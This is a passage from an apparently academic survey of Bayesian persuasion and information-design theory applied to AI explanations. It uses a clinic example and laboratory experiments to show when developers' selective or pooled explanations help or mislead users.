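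In the clinic example, suppose the developer can run two independent analyses of each record. Each is positive for every patient who needs treatment and for about 24% of the others. The developer shows a positive result whenever it has one. A patient who doesn't need treatment then has a 3 in 7 chance of at least one positive result, so the clinician again sees 60 positive results per 100 patients, half of them for patients who need treatment. If she took a positive result at face value, she would infer a 64% chance that the patient needs treatment. When she allows for the developer's selection, she infers a 50% chance and still treats. If the developer showed her a positive result from a laxer analysis, she would refuse to treat.

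So the developer can show only genuine evidence and still leave her no better off than without an explanation. Unraveling protected her because she knew the developer had a conclusive result for each patient. A duty to report every analysis wouldn't restore that protection, because the developer could run a single weak analysis and report it in full, as the prosecutor did in the original example.

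The result is less secure if the developer sometimes can't run any analysis. The developer would then have no evidence to present for some patients who need treatment, and the clinician can't treat patients just because no evidence was presented. If this happened for 5% of patients, the developer could get at most 57 treatments instead of 60. Arieli and Stewart also cite work by Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, who put tighter limits on what the user may believe after unexpected evidence and find conditions under which the sender can't reach the commitment payoff.

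### Published methods, logs and audits

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides commitment into three parts: the sender chooses a policy before seeing the case, tells the user honestly what it is, and then follows it. The developer of an AI product has some ways to approximate this, but none is fully binding.

| Safeguard | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
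| A published explanation method | How the software turns the model's output into an explanation | The model itself, which an update can change |
| A log of outputs | Which explanations users saw, and how often | Whether each explanation was justified, unless someone adds the outcomes |
| An outside audit | The behaviour of the version the auditor tested | Later versions, and cases unlike those in the test |

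A developer could follow a published method exactly and still change what its explanations mean by silently updating the model. Suppose the method shows "clear signs" whenever the model's score is above 0.8, which flags the usual 30 patients who don't need treatment. An update then raises scores, so the same rule flags 45 of them. If the clinician doesn't know about the update, she treats 75 patients instead of 60, and her correct decisions fall from 70 to 55, fewer than with no explanation. Recording the model version in each log entry and repeating the audit after each update would make this harder to hide.

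A log can be useful even if nobody learns which patients needed treatment. *Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) describes work by Lin and Liu on a sender whose deviations go unnoticed as long as each message appears as often as it should. In the clinic, checking that the software flags 60 patients in every 100 would be enough, because the developer earns the same fee for each patient and gains nothing by moving a flag from one to another. If the developer earned more from treating healthy patients, perhaps because they have fewer complications, it would move flags to them and the log would look the same. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* finds that repeated interaction can partly restore commitment by restricting how often each message appears, even when the user gets no feedback.

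It also matters whether the developer commits to the analysis or to how the results are reported. In Lyu and Suen's own model, the sender commits publicly to an analysis, sees the result in private and can then say anything about it. When the sender wants the same action whatever the facts, this achieves no more than cheap talk. A developer with that aim would therefore gain no credibility with the clinician by freezing and publishing its diagnostic model if it let a language model write up the results without constraint.

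Commitment doesn't have to be perfect, though. In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024), the sender announces a policy but has a fixed chance of being able to secretly choose the message instead. If this happens for 10% of the clinic's patients, the developer will show "clear signs" for all of them. For the flag to stay persuasive, the announced policy must flag only 36.5% of the remaining patients who don't need treatment, instead of 43%. The developer still gets 60 treatments and the clinician still makes 70 correct decisions.

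The developer can keep compensating in this way until it controls 3 in 7 cases, at which point the announced policy must be completely honest. If it controls more than that, no policy can make the flag credible, and the clinician treats nobody. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that, for almost all payoffs the user might have, a small chance of interference barely lowers the sender's payoff, even in the sender's worst equilibrium. (Fréchette and colleagues varied the same probability in their laboratory game.) Audits that bind a developer most of the time could therefore make its explanations believable without making them more useful.

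### Honesty when users come back

A developer with no formal commitment may still avoid lying because it wants users to believe it next time. Suppose the clinic sees one patient per period and the software's flags have always been honest. The clinician trusts the software until she catches a false flag, then ignores it permanently. Honesty earns the developer 0.3 fees per period on average. Falsely flagging a patient who doesn't need treatment earns one fee now, but with probability p the clinician catches the lie and the developer earns nothing from then on.

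Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of a fee in the next period as a share of a fee now. Honest income from the next period onwards is worth 0.3δ/(1 − δ), so the developer will stay honest if

p × 0.3δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ 1/(1 + 0.3p)

δ must be at least 0.77 if she catches every lie, and at least 0.94 if she catches one in five. δ can be read as the chance that the clinic will still be using the product when the next patient arrives. Then the developer must expect to serve about 4 patients in the first case and about 18 in the second. Both are very few for a commercial product.

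Detection is the harder condition to meet. A patient who has an unneeded treatment may feel well afterwards, so the treatment looks like a success. If the clinician caught only 1% of false flags, the developer would have to expect about 334 patients to have a reason to be honest, and more if detection took months. A developer about to withdraw a product has little reason to be honest.

### Why pooling is harder to sustain than honesty

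This developer earns 0.3 per patient by being honest, but would earn 0.6 under the clinic policy. Suppose the clinician always learns afterwards whether the patient needed treatment. When she finds that a flagged patient didn't need it, she can't tell whether the software was following its 3-in-7 rule or the developer was cheating. If she always forgave false flags, the developer would flag everyone.

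The developer will flag some of the patients who do not need treatment and leave others unflagged only if it is indifferent between the two. A flag earns a fee of 1, so a false flag must also reduce the value of the developer's future trust by exactly 1. False flags therefore earn nothing on balance, even when the policy calls for them. The developer is left with only the 0.3 it earns from patients who need treatment, the same as it would have earned by being honest.

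Best and Quigley prove a general version. A patient sender's highest average payoff from a policy is the average, over the states, of the lowest payoff from any message the policy uses in each state. In the clinic this gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Apart from coincidences in the payoffs, reputation can therefore match commitment only if the best policy involves no chance. Reputation can sustain a rule such as "flag everyone above 0.4" because the clinician can check each flagged patient against it.

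They also show that errors in the feedback reduce even an honest developer's income. In the repeated example above, the clinician never wrongly accused the developer. If her reviews are right only a fraction r of the time, she will sometimes punish it for an honest flag, and its average income falls to 0.3 × (2r − 1)/r. At r = 0.75, it earns 0.2 instead of 0.3.

The obstacle to pooling is that nobody else can see the randomization, but Best and Quigley suggest a way to reveal it. The seller shakes a coin in a cup, looks at it, and leaves the cup on the table. After deciding, the customer lifts the cup and records how the coin landed. In the clinic, the software could draw a random number for each patient and store it in a tamper-proof record. If a patient doesn't need treatment, the software would flag them only if the number is below 3/7. Afterwards anyone could check that it had followed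 the rule. With accurate feedback, a developer who values future payoffs enough would then earn the full 0.6.

If such a device replaced an honest policy, the clinician's correct decisions would fall from 100 to 70 per 100 patients, even though the device would appear to increase transparency.

### What review records change

Review sites often publish a star rating instead of relying on buyers to study the full history. Best and Quigley model a site that rates a seller "good" or "bad". A good rating lasts for a long series of reviews. If few enough of those reviews are bad, the seller keeps the rating for another series. Otherwise, the seller gets a bad rating for a fixed period, during which buyers ignore the seller. Buyers see only the current rating, so they don't know how soon the site will next reassess the seller.

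A long series evens out mistakes in individual reviews, so an honest seller rarely fails. It also lets the seller pool by recommending everything at some points in the series. A customer who knew when this was happening would stop listening, but since she doesn't, she relies on the average accuracy of the recommendations. Best and Quigley prove that the seller can get arbitrarily close to its commitment payoff in this way. The later journal article, *Persuasion for the long run*, similarly finds that persuasion often requires costly punishment when all feedback is public, but that a record of coarse summary statistics can support it without that cost.

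Whether buyers benefit depends on the pass mark, which is the share of bad reviews the site allows for recommended products. The site can enforce near-honesty by allowing only slightly more bad reviews than honest mistakes would produce. If it allows almost half of the reviews to be bad, the seller can pool as much as it could with commitment. In Best and Quigley's model, a site that takes a share of sellers' earnings sets a stricter test when buyers are quick to leave and sellers value having many buyers. If individual reviews are very noisy, buyers and sellers are both likely to gain from the site. If reviews are accurate, a public history would have supported honesty without the site, which almost certainly helps sellers and hurts buyers.

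Reputation therefore gives a developer an incentive to be believed, which can require much less than full disclosure. The clinician acts on a flag that is right half the time. If a test accepted this error rate, a developer could keep a top rating indefinitely, and the clinician would learn from the rating only that the flag was still just good enough to follow.

Best and Quigley compare their model with a 2002 rule from a self-regulating body for the American securities industry, which required brokerages to publish the distribution of their recommendations. "Buy" recommendations fell from 60% of the total to 51% almost immediately and to 42% by the following year, and prices began to respond more strongly to them. This fits the idea that a public summary makes advice more selective and more credible, although a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effect of other changes in the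 market.

Reviewers may also have their own motives. *Designing Social Learning* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2024) studies reviewers who care about future customers. Such a reviewer wants the next customer to buy even at a loss, because the purchase will produce another review for later customers. The paper shows that this conflict of interest makes reviews inevitably noisy, even if reviewers can commit to a way of writing them.

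### Reputation when some developers may be principled

So far the clinician has been certain that the developer is self-interested. Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022), in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, suppose that the user thinks the sender might be a type that follows a fixed rule regardless of profit. In the clinic, this type could be a principled developer that flags everyone who needs treatment and only 1 in 7 of those who don't. A self-interested developer can imitate the principled one. A developer's reputation is the probability the clinician assigns to its being principled.

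Now a false flag lowers the developer's reputation without destroying it, because a principled developer sometimes makes one too. Declining to flag a patient who doesn't need treatment raises the developer's reputation. An earlier theorem by Fudenberg and Levine implies that a developer that values future earnings enough can earn almost as much as it would by following the principled rule, which is 0.4 per patient. If the principled rule flagged close to 3 in 7 of the patients who don't need treatment, the developer could earn close to 0.6 per patient.

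Mathevet and colleagues use proofs and computer calculations to work out how the sender (here, the developer) behaves in its preferred equilibrium. With a low reputation, the developer lies so often that the clinician is only just willing to follow its advice, and it must lose some extra trust after a false flag, or it would lie more. In the middle range, the expected change in reputation is enough to balance the fee, so no extra loss of trust is needed. With a very high reputation, the developer flags everyone, and the clinician still follows its advice because she is almost sure the developer is principled. Mathevet and colleagues offer Toyota's safety recalls and Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal examples of firms that relaxed their standards when they were most popular.

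As the self-interested developer becomes more patient, its behaviour approaches the clinic policy over almost the whole range of reputations. It flags about 3 in 7 of the patients who don't need treatment, even if the principled developer would flag far fewer. The proof assumes that lying increases with reputation. This held in nearly all the paper's calculations for patient senders, but the paper doesn't prove it. The clinician's hope that some developers are principled therefore lets the others pool. This is temporary, because a self-interested developer's reputation tends towards zero in the long run.

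For any given degree of patience, imitating a type whose principled rule is too close to 3 in 7 earns the developer no more than it could earn with no reputation to build, unless its reputation is already extremely high. A developer that wants to benefit from pooling therefore does better to imitate a noticeably more honest type.

### Rival explainers

A second developer might reveal what the first one hides. Suppose an insurer's software examines the same patients, and the insurer gains whenever the clinician decides against treatment. If the first developer pools 30 patients who need treatment with 30 who don't, the insurer can show the clinician which patients need it and cut treatments from 60 to 30. If the insurer tried to hide patients who needed treatment, the first developer would reveal them. Neither can gain from leaving the clinician uncertain, so she learns everything. Paul Milgrom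 and John Roberts found in 1986 that when senders can't state falsehoods, full disclosure is the only equilibrium if, in every state, at least one sender wants that state known.

A rival that also earned a fee for each treatment would have no reason to expose the pooling. Rivals with opposed interests may not help either if each can describe only its own product. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two drug companies that can each reveal everything about their own drug or nothing. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half of the patients always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%.

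| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals everything |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25% and 25% | 40% and 20% |
| Company 1 reveals everything | 20% and 40% | 34% and 34% |

The table gives the share of patients who buy from company 1 and from company 2. Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever its rival does, because bad news about its own drug sends the undemanding patients to the rival. Both therefore reveal nothing and sell to 25% each. If they colluded, both would reveal everything and sell to 34% each. Competition reduces disclosure here, but if each company could also publish evidence about the other's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

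Gentzkow and Kamenica identify the condition under which competition never leaves the user with less information than collusion would, whatever the senders want. Each sender must be able, whatever the others reveal, to bring about on its own any more informative outcome that all of them could produce together. If this condition fails, competition leaves the user with less information than collusion for some sender preferences. Two AI assistants that can each analyse any product on the market would come closer to meeting the condition than two that know only their own makers' products.

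Sellers may disclose more when there are many of them, even if each can describe only its own offer. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that each sender reveals more as the number of rivals grows, approaching full disclosure as that number goes to infinity. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), the user picks one of several senders and gets the whole benefit of the information whenever the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences. However, *Dynamic Competitive Persuasion* (Whitmeyer, 2018) finds that two sellers competing over many periods for short-lived buyers reveal less when the horizon is longer.

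Gentzkow and Kamenica's result also assumes that senders disclose at the same time. If they take turns, each may withhold something it would like the user to know, because disclosing it could prompt rivals to reveal more. Another assumption is that no sender can drown out the others with useless messages. That is doubtful when a language model can easily generate any number of plausible reasons and the user has time to read only a few.

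## Theory of users who do not reason as Bayesians

Nearly every user in the models so far knows the developer's explanation policy and draws the right conclusions from it, so explanations don't leave her worse off on average. A user who takes explanations at face value, skims them or misjudges how much they prove doesn't have this guarantee. Whether she ends up worse off depends on how the developer responds to her mistake, and some mistakes force the developer to give her better evidence.

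*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, by Yifan Guo and Jann Spiess, compares two ways of reading an explanation that shows only some of a case's features. A naive user updates on the features she sees and ignores why she sees those and not others. A sophisticated user knows the rule that picks the features and treats the choice itself as evidence:

naive belief = P(case | features shown)

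sophisticated belief = P(case | features shown, and the rule chose to show these)

### Five signs, two of them shown

Suppose a disease has five possible signs, each independently present in half of all patients, and the software can show the clinician at most two. Because the developer earns a fee for each treatment, the software shows only signs that are present, and as many of them as it can. If more than two are present, it picks two at random.

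Before the explanation, a naive clinician and a sophisticated one both expect the patient to have 2.5 of the five signs. The explanation then shows them two signs. The naive clinician assumes that each of the other three still has a 50% chance of being present, so she expects 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5 signs in all. The sophisticated clinician knows that she would see two signs for any patient who has at least two. Of the 32 equally likely combinations, 26 have two or more signs, and these 26 contain 75 signs in total, so she expects 75/26, or about 2.88.

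Averaged over all patients, the sophisticated clinician's estimate is 2.5, as Bayes plausibility requires. The naive clinician's average is about 3.4, although every sign she saw was real. Suppose the benefit of treatment is the number of signs minus three. Without any explanation, the naive clinician would treat nobody. With explanations, she treats 26 of every 32 patients, and because those patients have 2.88 signs on average, her treatments do slightly more harm than good.

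The sophisticated clinician would treat nobody under this policy either. To persuade her, the developer could show two signs for every patient with three or more, but for only seven in ten of those with exactly two. The patients for whom two signs are shown would have three on average, so she would treat all of them, 23 in every 32 patients, with no expected gain or loss.

### Choosing features for naive and sophisticated users

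In the main model in Guo and Spiess's paper, the designer and the user both want an accurate picture of the case, and the only obstacle is that the user has time for just a few features. Even so, a policy that is ideal for sophisticated users can fail badly with naive ones.

In an example adapted from one of theirs, a record has a minor item worth 0 or 1 and a major item worth 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The software can show only one item. It shows the minor item when their sum is odd and the major item otherwise. A sophisticated user can always work out the hidden item. If she sees a minor item of 1, for instance, the sum must be odd, so the major item must be 0. A naive user who sees the same thing guesses 4.5 for the major item. Her squared error averages 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the software always showed the major item. Raising the 9 can make this gap arbitrarily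 large.

The best policy for sophisticated users is also hard to find. Guo and Spiess prove that the problem is NP-hard even when every feature is a yes-or-no fact and the software may show only one of them. For naive users, a program can simply try every small set of features on each case and keep the one that leads to the best estimate. Guo and Spiess recommend designing for naive users, because a sophisticated user with a correct model of the policy does at least as well as a naive one under any policy.

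They tested such policies on survey data from 1,521 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. A simulated naive user estimated a home's hidden value and its other characteristics. The error score is 1 for a user who sees no features.

| Features shown | Error score |
|---|---|
| One, chosen separately for each home | 0.39 |
| Ten, the same for every home | 0.39 |
| Ten, chosen separately for each home | 0.16 |
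| All 43 | 0.24 |

Showing ten well-chosen features beat showing all 43 partly because a true fact can mislead a user who relies on habit to fill in missing information. If large homes usually have high values, learning the size of a large but cheap home pushes her estimate the wrong way. The selection rule also had an advantage because it scored each feature by how close it would bring her estimate to the home's actual reported value, while a real tool could use only its own estimate as the target. The choice of features therefore carried information about the home's value that the 43 features did not contain.

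Drawing inferences from which features were selected had mixed results. With one feature selected per home, a simulated sophisticated user had an error of 0.34 on artificial homes, compared with 0.42 for a naive user. On real homes, the sophisticated user did slightly worse than the naive one, with an error of 0.44 compared with 0.39. Guo and Spiess attribute this to the statistical model behind the sophisticated user's inferences, which described real homes imperfectly.

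They also outline an extension to conflicting interests, in which the user has her own prior and her own measure of a good decision, and the designer chooses the policy that is best by its own measure. They don't solve this version, but expect highlighting to hold up reasonably well because it can't misstate a feature. A designer with other aims would deceive mainly by leaving out what matters most, and the five-sign example suggests that omission still leaves a lot of room for deception. Against naive users, such a designer could run the same easy search with a different target. For example, an estate agent's software could look for the ten true facts that raise a buyer's estimate most.

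### Users who choose inconsistently

A user can understand an explanation perfectly and still act on it unreliably. Quantal response is a standard way to describe this: people choose better options more often, but not always. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, apply it to persuasion. The user takes an action with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × advantage))

where the advantage is how much better she expects the action to be than the alternative, and β measures her consistency. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect rationality.

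In the clinic example, if the posterior is μ, treating is right with probability μ and not treating with probability 1 − μ, so the advantage of treating is 2μ − 1. For β = 5,

P(treat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(2μ − 1)))

This clinician treats half the time when her posterior is 50%, 86% of the time when it is 68%, and 99% of the time when she is certain that the patient needs treatment. The original clinic policy gives her a posterior of exactly 50% for each of the 60 flagged patients, so she treats only about 30 of them, no more than she would treat under full disclosure.

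The developer's payoff graph is now a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a step, and its concave envelope touches the curve at a posterior of about 0.68. The best policy therefore flags all 30 patients who need treatment and about 14 of the 70 who don't (21%, compared with 43% under the step).

| Explanation policy | Patients flagged, per 100 | Treated | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0 | 12 | 65 |
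| Best against a perfectly rational clinician | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Full disclosure | 30 | 30 | 99 |
| Best against this clinician | 44 | 38 | 83 |

A perfectly rational clinician would make only 70 correct decisions under the policy designed for her. The inconsistent clinician makes 83, because the developer has to convince her more thoroughly. Feng and colleagues prove that when the user has two options and the developer cares only about which one she takes, the developer's best policy reveals less the more rational the user is.

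They also ask how a developer should choose a policy without knowing how consistent its users are. If the developer's payoff depends only on the user's action, the best policy for perfectly rational users always achieves at least half the payoff of a tailored policy. In the clinic, it leads to 30 treatments instead of 38. When there are many possible states, this guarantee holds only if the policy pools the strong cases but identifies each weak case truthfully. Pooling the weak cases as well makes no difference to a perfectly rational user, who declines them all. But an inconsistent user sometimes acts on a weak case, and the developer gains if the user can tell the more promising weak cases from the hopeless ones.

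If the developer's payoff also depends on the facts, for example because some patients are more profitable to treat than others, no single policy guarantees the developer any fixed share of the best payoff. The developer would then need at least a rough idea of how consistent its users are.

### Users who read only what is worth reading

Under the original clinic policy, a perfectly rational clinician makes 70 correct decisions whether or not she reads the explanations, so if reading takes any effort, she will stop reading and treat nobody. Suppose she reads the explanations for either all 100 patients or none, and the effort of reading them all is as bad for her as making five wrong decisions. She will then read only if doing so gives her at least 75 correct decisions, so the developer can flag at most 25 patients who don't need treatment. If the effort were as bad as 30 wrong decisions,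 she would read only under full disclosure, and if it were any worse, she wouldn't read under any policy.

Bloedel and Segal (2021), in *Persuading a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, also study users who choose how closely to read. The cost of attention is proportional to the mutual information between the message and what the user takes from it, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other. They too find that higher attention costs tend to make the best policy more informative.

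How the sender uses detail depends on its interests. A seller who only wants a customer to buy may give plenty of detail about products she would be better off without, because a busy customer will misjudge some of them and buy. A sender that wants the user to decide well should also often stop short of full disclosure. It does best to pool cases with medium and high stakes and to give full details when the stakes are low. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* explains that this makes the user pay closer attention to the medium-stakes cases and improves her decisions overall. A user therefore can't tell from an explanation's length alone whose interests it serves.

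The argument for withholding information depends on how the user's attention is limited. In their 2019 presentation of the model, Bloedel and Segal note that full disclosure is best for a sender that shares the user's interests if the user has a fixed capacity for attention, or if there are only two possible states. They also find that even this sender needs commitment. The sender doesn't bear the effort of reading, so it wants the user to read more closely than she would choose to and is tempted to exaggerate the stakes. Users who expect this will believe at most a plain yes or no.

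### Supplying an interpretation instead of a fact

A persuader can also change how the user interprets the facts she has, without changing the facts themselves. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), in *Using Models to Persuade*, call this model persuasion. By "model" they mean an interpretation that specifies how likely the known facts would be in each possible state.

In their main example, an entrepreneur's first two start-ups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor wants to estimate the chance that the sixth will succeed, and initially considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. In truth, the same chance applied to all five, and an investor who assumed this would estimate 57%. But a persuader tells her that the chance changed after the second failure, so only the last three results count, and she estimates 80%.

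She also finds the persuader's false story more convincing, because the observed record has a probability of 8.3% under that story and only 1.7% under the true one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt whichever story on offer makes the known facts most probable. An AI vendor could tell the same story about a tool that got its first two cases wrong and its next three right, by crediting the improvement to an update.

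This way of judging stories limits the persuader, because an interpretation that makes the facts unsurprising can't also make them revealing. For the clinic, Bayes' rule gives

P(facts) × P(need | facts) = P(facts | need) × P(need) ≤ P(need)

An interpretation that moves the clinician from 30% to 50% can therefore give the facts a probability of at most 0.3/0.5 = 60%. If her own reading of the record made the facts more probable than that, she would keep it. But any detailed medical record is improbable in all its particulars, so her own reading seldom makes the facts that probable. For the same reason, Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that more data may not help. A longer record with a lot of randomness gives a persuader more points at which to claim that things changed.

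Competition between interpreters leaves the user close to her prior, whereas in the previous section competition between rivals with opposed interests and access to the same evidence revealed everything. Here, rivals try to fit the facts better than each other, and the stories that fit best are those in which nothing surprising has happened, so she has little reason to change her belief. Even an honest adviser may do better with a false story that leads to the right belief, because a rival's story could fit the facts better than the true one.

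Many AI explanations are better described as model persuasion than as new signals. Guo and colleagues proved that an explanation has no value to an ideal reasoner who already has the facts it is computed from. Yet a coloured patch may well change the mind of a physician who is already looking at the scan, by indicating which part of the image to treat as meaningful. A chatbot's reasons can do the same with product details already on the page. Model persuasion fits less well for, say, a rejected loan applicant, who doesn't know the lender's rule and learns about it from the explanation.

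The theory assumes a naive user who can't think of new interpretations herself, doesn't distrust one because a biased party offers it, and doesn't take into account that the persuader chose it after seeing the facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results broadly hold if she demands a better fit from more biased persuaders. Unlike a Bayesian, she can end up worse off on average than if she had kept her own interpretation. They also find that a persuader facing several people does better with private messages tailored to each. An assistant that writes a new explanation for every user could easily provide these.

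Other papers vary what the persuader knows and controls. In Aina's *Tailored Stories*, the persuader supplies interpretations without knowing what the user will observe, much as the writer of a product's documentation does. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), the persuader controls both the data and the interpretation. It can withhold data but not fake it, and it can give an incorrect interpretation of accurate data. A shopping assistant has both powers when it chooses which true facts about a laptop to present and tells the user what they mean.

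### Which errors help the developer

Experiments have found that people often depart from Bayes' rule in systematic ways. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that the graph method still works for many such errors. The method requires only that the user's belief be a fixed distortion of the correct posterior. The developer plots its payoff against the correct posterior, based on what the user will do after distorting it, and then finds the best line as before.

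One common distortion is conservatism, in which the user moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, give the correct posterior needed to persuade someone who moves a share α of the way:

prior + (threshold − prior) / α

If the clinician gives the evidence half its proper weight (α = 1/2), the correct posterior must reach 0.3 + 0.2/0.5 = 70% before she treats. The developer can then flag only 13 patients who don't need treatment. At α = 2/7 she treats only when the evidence makes the need certain, so the developer discloses everything and all her decisions are correct. Below 2/7, no evidence can persuade her to treat, so the developer's payoff is zero and her correct decisions fall back to 70.

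Base-rate neglect helps the developer. Suppose the clinician gives the base rate half its weight by taking the square root of the prior odds. She then treats odds of 3 to 7 as a 40% chance of need instead of 30%, and the developer can flag 46 patients who don't need treatment. Correlation neglect helps the developer even more. If the software presents one finding in five different forms and she counts them as five independent findings, very weak evidence looks strong. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy, de Barreda and Razin that a sender who can split a message into enough parts gets close to its best possible outcome.

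The table gives the results of the developer's best policy against each kind of clinician.

| The clinician | Patients treated, per 100 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| believes every flag | 100 | 30 |
| counts one finding as five | 89 | 41 |
| gives the base rate half its weight | 76 | 54 |
| reasons by Bayes' rule | 60 | 70 |
| reads only if it is worth the effort (cost of 5) | 55 | 75 |
| gives the evidence half its weight | 43 | 87 |
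| chooses inconsistently (β = 5) | 38 | 83 |

Errors that make a user see more in an explanation than it contains help the developer, and leave her worse off than the 70 correct decisions she would make with no explanation. Errors that make her harder to move protect her, as long as she can still be moved, because the developer has to offer better evidence. (For the clinician who finds reading an effort, the benefit goes to her patients, since the effort uses up what she gains.)

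De Clippel and Zhang find the same protection for a customer who is biased against a product. Their formula also applies to the earlier clinic variant in which patients' need was spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the clinician's threshold was 0.7. If she gave the evidence 57% of its proper weight, the developer would flag only patients above 0.7 instead of everyone above 0.4, and she would always decide correctly.

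This ranking of errors assumes that the developer wants the same action whatever the facts. De Clippel and Zhang prove that if the sender's payoff can depend on the facts, no two distortions in a broad class can be ranked for every situation. In their example, Abe wants his manager to give him a project if it is a good one, but she will give it to Bob if she becomes more than 80% sure that it is good. With a Bayesian manager, Abe has to hold back evidence to keep her at 80%, and his average payoff is 0.25. If she gives the evidence only 90% of its weight, he can reveal more, letting the correct probability that the project is good reach 83%, and his average payoff rises to 0.30.

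The protection also depends on the developer knowing about the error and adjusting to it. If the developer kept the original clinic policy, the clinician who gives evidence half its weight would put a flagged patient's chance of need at only 40%, so she would treat nobody and gain nothing.

Pan and colleagues show that a developer can learn how much weight a user gives to evidence from her actions alone. The developer starts with evidence strong enough to persuade anyone who can be persuaded, then weakens it in small steps until she declines. It approaches the limit from the strong side because it loses only a little income when the evidence is slightly too strong, but loses the whole treatment when the evidence is slightly too weak. The income it loses while learning grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of patients, so it barely increases as patients are added.

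In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), even a conservative user eventually comes to believe the correct posterior if she repeatedly receives information pointing to it. A sender therefore gains from persuading her in several steps, and the user may lose some of the protection that her caution gave her against a single explanation.

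## Laboratory games between senders and receivers

The models make exact predictions, but these are hard to test in a real clinic. Nguyen (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory*, points out that an observer can't see how much each side already knows, what evidence the persuader could have produced, or what either side wants. Economists therefore run games with coloured balls and cards. They set the prior by telling players how many there are of each colour, and they set what each side wants by paying players under known rules. A computer records every policy a sender chooses, so researchers can measure how far each one is from the best policy.

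This precision makes the games less realistic. The players are mostly students or online workers who play for small sums, the messages are usually just colours, and the games don't involve an AI system.

### One red ball in three

Fréchette and colleagues tested their combined game of cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion on 384 undergraduates at New York University. A computer draws a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 if she guesses the ball's colour correctly. The sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red, whatever the ball's colour.

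As in their model, the sender announces a plan, learns the ball's colour and can then secretly revise the plan, but the original plan still determines the message with a probability that both players know. He sets the plan with sliders for how often each message ("red", "blue" or a blank) is sent for each colour. The receiver says how she would guess after each possible message.

The researchers set that probability, the level of commitment, at 20%, 80% or 100%. At each level, some groups could send false messages. For the other groups, the software blocked "red" for a blue ball and "blue" for a red one, but always allowed a blank message. This made six treatments, and each student played only one, as either sender or receiver, for 25 paid rounds. Partners changed at random after every round, so nobody could build a reputation. The main results come from the last ten rounds, after the students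 had had time to learn the game.

When the sender is fully committed to his plan and may send false messages, his best plan is the clinic policy with slightly different numbers. He says "red" whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. A receiver who sees "red" then has an even chance of being right if she guesses red, so the sender wins two thirds of the rounds rather than the one third he would win by being honest.

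If the sender cannot send false messages, he can get the same result with blank ones. He sends a blank for every red ball and for half of the blue balls, and reports "blue" for the rest. He hides the good news of a red ball because a blank persuades the receiver only if enough blanks are sent for red balls.

To measure how much senders revealed, Fréchette and colleagues worked out how an ideal Bayesian receiver would guess under each sender's policy and correlated her guesses with the true colour. The correlation is 0 if the messages never help her and 1 if she would always be right. Under the sender's best plan, the ball is red a third of the time, she guesses red two thirds of the time, and both happen a third of the time. The covariance is therefore 1/3 − (1/3 × 2/3) = 1/9, the colour and the guess each have a variance of 2/9, and the correlation is 0.5. Because the measure uses an ideal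 receiver, real receivers' mistakes don't affect it directly.

| Messages | | 20% commitment | 80% commitment | 100% commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be false | Predicted | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Can be false | Predicted | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

As the theory predicts, commitment made senders more informative when the rules let them lie and less informative when they didn't. A simple habit, such as a general liking for honesty, could hardly produce both changes. But both changes were smaller than predicted. From the lowest commitment to the highest, informativeness rose by 68% of the predicted amount when senders could lie and fell by only 26% of the predicted amount when they couldn't.

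### What senders did when they could revise

In the groups with 80% commitment, the same senders first made a binding plan and then had a chance to revise it. Where messages could be false, informativeness was 0.43 in the binding stage and 0.02 after revision. Senders had often planned to say "blue" for some of the blue balls, but they mostly switched to "red" once they saw a blue ball. Where messages could not be false, informativeness rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Senders who had planned to send a blank for the red ball revealed it instead, and those who had planned to reveal a blue ball sent a blank.

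By the same measure, the theory's best plans would score 0.60 and 0.71 in the binding stage, then 0 and 1 after revision. The students were therefore very close to the theory when they acted opportunistically and much further from it when they had to plan. Their opportunistic behavior supports the claim that a developer free to choose what to show after seeing a patient's record would show "clear signs" every time. The students had only a $2 prize at stake, and they largely ignored their promises once they could break them unseen.

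### Commitment blindness

The most surprising result came under full commitment, where theory predicts that a ban on false messages makes no difference. In the experiment, informativeness was 0.77 with the ban and 0.34 without it. When the ball was red, an ideal receiver would on average have put the chance of red at 79% with the ban and 53% without it.

To find out why, Fréchette and colleagues used a clustering program to sort senders' strategies in the groups with 80% commitment into four types. Where lying was possible, 46% of strategies were close to the theory's best plan. In another 30%, the sender said "red" whatever the ball's color, in both stages. Always saying "red" makes sense after revision, when the receiver can't see what the sender is doing, but it is a mistake in the binding stage, because she can see that the plan makes "red" meaningless.

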